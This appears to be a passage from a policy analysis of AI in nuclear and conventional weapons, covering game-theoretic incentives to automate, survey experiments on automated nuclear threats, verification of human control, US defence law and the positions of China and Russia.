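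Mistakes change the result. If *r* is above 2, automating leaves a country worse off whatever its rival does, so it keeps supervision without any agreement. If *r* is between 1 and 2, each country does best by copying the other, and good information about the rival's weapons may be enough to keep both restrained. Breaking a promise that the rival is keeping benefits a country only if *r* is below 1.

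The scores are invented, but they help show where people disagree. Horowitz's argument that militaries want their systems to work amounts to a claim that *r* is high and that armed forces know it. He notes, for example, that the difficulty of fully validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to American forces adopting it. But governments act on what they believe *r* to be, and overconfident leaders may automate when they would have been better off holding back, even if their rivals did not. Officials in the same country can also disagree, and Horowitz expects friction between officers who distrust unproven technology and governments that want to adopt it quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which treats slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", implies that *r* is small compared with the harm of falling behind.

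The harm caused by delay also varies. A ship under missile attack may sink if its defences can't fire until a human approves, whereas a state whose submarines could still retaliate a week after an attack loses little by taking longer over a nuclear decision. Such a state should therefore find it easier to keep a promise of human control over nuclear use.

Rival states also face each other repeatedly, and Kritski and Almeida reject the idea that AI is a race with a finish line. If one state automates and its rival can follow a year later, the first state's advantage is temporary, and both then live with the faster weapons.

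### The case for removing the human

Some leaders might want to give up control even if the machine were no faster than a person. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz apply this to nuclear threats in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). A threat to attack a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer doesn't fear retaliation, so giving it the decision could make the threat more believable.

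The Soviet Union built something close to this. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker, who still had to act. The system was defensive, meant to guarantee retaliation after an American first strike. Accounts differ on whether it was ever fully in service.

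Schwartz and Horowitz studied an offensive use. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin himself decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning network detects NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

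The researchers showed the scenario to two samples of the British public and to 117 members of parliament (MPs). Each member of the public read one version, and each MP read both in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12 percentage points higher | Higher | No difference, about 39% either way |
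| Support for using force anyway | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20% of people strongly opposed defying an automated threat, compared with 11% for an ordinary one. Support for using force was still between 42% and 47%. Respondents did not see Russia as more threatening when it automated its threat, or become more supportive of military spending, so the tactic caused less political backlash than the researchers had expected.

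The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, or thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from such an unprecedented threat. They concede that the lack of any effect on credibility suggests states have limited incentives to automate.

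*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), their August article for a wider audience, describes automated threats as more credible and more effective without qualification, but each of those findings was missing from one of the three samples. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a leader could plausibly expect some advantage from automating.

The scenario also told respondents that the system was on, which a real government would not know for certain. A real leader would have to prove this, and software is as hard to show to an enemy as to an inspector. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a small chance that the system is active could frighten the target, and that a leader could stage a demonstration.

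An automated threat is also dangerous to the country that makes it. Suppose the system checks for an attack once a day and, in the confusion of a crisis, gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100 checks. Over a 30-day standoff, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%, and any false alarm would launch a nuclear weapon. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of such an accident might help the threat succeed. But a leader who makes the threat and wants to survive the crisis also has to fear the accident.

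Schwartz and Horowitz want governments to prepare for adversaries that try automation, but do not recommend it themselves. A note from the Royal Australian Air Force, apparently on their August article, lists the remedies as deterrence, safeguards and bans on nuclear automation. The states that joined a ban would probably be those least tempted to automate.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, however, argued in 2019 that the United States needs its own automated dead hand because faster weapons leave too little time to respond. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) replied that an AI might not have recognised Stanislav Petrov's alarm as false. Horowitz's earlier argument also counts against automation, since he expects leaders to avoid giving up control over escalation. Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that a fixation on AI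 launching weapons distracts researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats. Automated launch does look less likely than bad advice to a human leader, but Russia has not publicly promised to rule it out.

### What inspectors can and cannot see

Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone waits for its operator's approval, because that may depend only on its software. Su and colleagues point out that AI does not necessarily change a weapon's physical signature. It may be even harder to establish how much AI influenced a decision and what people contributed. For nuclear forces, Su and colleagues consider the access needed for verification practically impossible, even between states that cooperate.

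A weapon's behaviour gives some evidence of whether a state is keeping its promise, but it mostly helps to detect breaches. If a battery returns fire within half a second, no person approved that shot. A one-minute delay could mean that an officer considered the shot or that a programmer added the delay. A state could also keep its promise throughout peacetime, then switch to automatic operation on the first day of a crisis.

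Disarmament specialists have worked on the related problem of how to prove something about a warhead without revealing its design. From 2007, Norway and the United Kingdom developed a device that measures radiation from a closed container and shows inspectors only a green or a red light. Engineers could try a similar approach with software. Two navies would agree on a set of simulated encounters, the navy being inspected would load its vessel's software onto a sealed computer, and the computer would display only "pass" or "fail".

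Once inspectors leave, a navy can replace a vessel's software in minutes, whereas a warhead stays the same. Inspectors could confirm that the vessel carries the version that passed inspection by reading the software's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But they would have to board the vessel and trust the equipment that reads the code.

| Step | What it could show a rival | What the host would give away | What would stay hidden |
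|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration about a named system | The exact limit the state accepts | Which systems it considers sensitive | Whether the declaration is true |
| Exchange of test procedures | Which failures the state looks for | Where and how it expects to fight | The results, and the software in service |
| Visit to a command post | Staffing, physical keys, the time officers get in a drill | Layout, routines and equipment | What happens on other days |
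| Sealed software test | That one version passed | Little, if the seal holds | Whether a later update changed it |

A site visit is most useful for checking hardware. If a launch circuit stays open until a person turns a key, an engineer can confirm this by tracing the wires, though few governments would let a rival's engineer do so. Even then, the engineer could confirm only that a person has to act, not whether that person would have time to decide or independent information.

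Checks can deter cheating even if they don't always catch it. In the payoff table with *r* at 0, a country that secretly automates scores 4 if its rival never finds out and 2 if the rival finds out and automates too. Cheating therefore raises the country's expected score only if the chance of discovery is below one half. If mistakes lower the cheating country's score by half a point, a one-in-four chance of discovery is enough to remove the gain. But the rival has to discover the cheating before the crisis in which the country planned to use its advantage.

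Trust between the largest nuclear powers is declining. New START, the treaty that let the United States and Russia inspect each other's missile and bomber bases, has expired.

### General promises and limits on named systems

Su and colleagues propose two tiers of rules for AI in nuclear forces. A two-tier approach has also gained support in the talks on autonomous weapons. The upper tier would set general norms, starting with a promise by all nine nuclear-armed states to keep human control over nuclear decisions. In the lower tier, these states would identify the systems where advanced AI worries them most, accept technical red lines for each, and update the red lines as the technology changes.

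This division suits a technology that is hard to define. Limits on a model's size or computing power soon go out of date, and a rule that makes sense for launch orders may be useless for a warning radar. A general norm, such as "humans decide on nuclear use", lasts longer but gives little guidance on particular cases. With a specific limit, such as "no software may raise the alert level of this missile brigade", an officer can tell when it has been broken.

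Su and colleagues would extend the lower tier to conventional systems that affect nuclear weapons, including missile defences and space-based and underwater sensors. Few other proposals would limit the tracking of a rival's submarines. These limits would be among the hardest to negotiate, because states would have to name the systems they rely on most.

The states concerned lack a suitable place to talk. The five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have discussed AI together, but India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside that group, and the five may fear giving those four an advantage. Su and colleagues see some promise in Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an American-led forum of more than 40 states that includes nuclear-armed states from inside and outside that group. The forum is too diverse to reach consensus, but officials can speak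 frankly there.

Until verification improves, Su and colleagues recommend starting with agreements between allies. Like-minded states could standardise how they test military AI and simulate attacks on it, and later exchange results and set up joint data centres. This would build expertise, but the first agreements would bind the states least likely to fight each other.

### American policy and law

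The United States has published more rules on military AI than its main rivals, so outsiders can follow how its rules change. In 2025 and 2026, the executive branch pushed for speed while Congress mostly asked for reports.

The U.S. Congress has written part of the human-control promise on nuclear weapons into law. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act passed in December 2024, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, or the checks that confirm an order is genuine. Only Congress can repeal this law, whereas a new administration can rewrite a policy document such as the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

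However, the law is narrower than the 2022 promise, because its principle of human action covers only executing a decision, while the promise also covers actions critical to "informing" it. The same section supports using AI to secure early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. A president could therefore base a decision on a summary that no person had checked without violating the law's principle, as long as people carried out the order. Section 1638 also contains no reporting duty or penalty.

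For conventional weapons, the main rule is still the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and reliable performance under realistic conditions, according to a summary by the Department of Defense. A person need not control each shot, so an officer can assess an area and deploy a weapon that then operates alone. Senior officials must normally review such a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

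Congress has gradually made changes and exceptions to the directive more visible. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace the steps through three annual defence acts:

- The act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.
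- The act for fiscal 2026 requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

The waiver notices must be unclassified, although the Pentagon may add a secret annex. They go to congressional committees, but they come closer to outside verification than anything in the summit texts. Members of Congress can question officials under oath, which no foreign inspector can do. Basumallik and colleagues identify a gap in the law, which does not require a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than planned.

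The fiscal 2026 act also requires a common method for assessing the Pentagon's major AI systems, with the first assessments due by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that this threshold could leave out powerful systems with few users. One example might be a tool for a small team of nuclear planners.

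National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, President Donald Trump's June 2026 order to revise the directive, also requires an annual review. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, so it does not abandon human authority. But its instruction to remove barriers to rapid deployment applies to the reviews that put that authority into practice. It also directs the Pentagon to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use, according to Senator Gallego's office.

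Both houses of Congress responded in their drafts of the next defence act. The House version would require procedures that identify which commanders or operators authorise, supervise and end each use of force. After an incident, a government could then quickly establish whether anyone had ordered a shot. The Senate committee's version is more detailed and would write the directive's standard into law. It would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee's version does not mention waivers, so it is unclear whether that exception would survive.

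Terminology remains a weak point in these guardrails. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. A rule for one category does little if a programme office can classify its weapon under another.

### China and Russia

China has moved towards the principle of human control but has not explained how it applies that principle. In 2024 it reached an understanding with the United States on nuclear use, which Paul Scharre and Michael Depp called a valuable first step in War on the Rocks. A year later, however, it abstained on the UN resolution on nuclear command systems. Its arsenal is on course to grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. A larger force should be harder to destroy, which would reduce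 the temptation to automate, but it may also lead rivals to invest more in tracking it.

Russia has moved the least. Su and colleagues write that it was reportedly reluctant to engage when the United States sought a joint promise among the five recognised nuclear powers. Like the United States, it later voted against the UN resolution. Horowitz offers a strategic reason for Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear systems. A country that considers its conventional forces inferior may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. If that reasoning applies to Russia, it may remain reluctant even if disputes over wording are resolved.

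### What these guardrails do about deliberate escalation

Most of these measures do little to restrain a government that chooses to escalate, or to limit competition in counterforce. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because it has no agreed definition and no means of accountability. He warns that militaries could use AI-guided weapons against a rival's nuclear infrastructure, and writes that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan, though he gives no details.

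Kimball would go further than the summit texts. He wants a formal commitment to human control, ideally a binding one, and technical talks on "firebreaks" that would automatically block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. He also wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation and declare that their weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. These changes to nuclear posture would slow deliberate decisions as well as mistaken ones.

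Su and colleagues argue that, in the short to medium term, nuclear-armed states will accept only measures that reduce misunderstanding without fundamentally changing their forces or strategies. The UN votes support that forecast, since no nuclear-armed state voted even for a demand for human control. Some states without nuclear weapons object that reducing risks makes possessing nuclear weapons look normal and delays disarmament.

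The payoff table helps explain why states have accepted some measures and not others. A government that fears its own system's errors has a selfish reason to test and supervise it. It has no such reason to limit software that reliably finds a rival's submarines, because *r* is close to zero and the software gives it a real military advantage. Only an agreement could restrain competition over such software, and it would have to cover the capabilities that states most want to hide.

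Preventing mistakes can also prevent some deliberate escalation. A leader might order a first strike because a faulty report shows the enemy preparing one, and a better check on the report might stop that order. The check would not stop a leader who has accurate information and believes a first strike would succeed.
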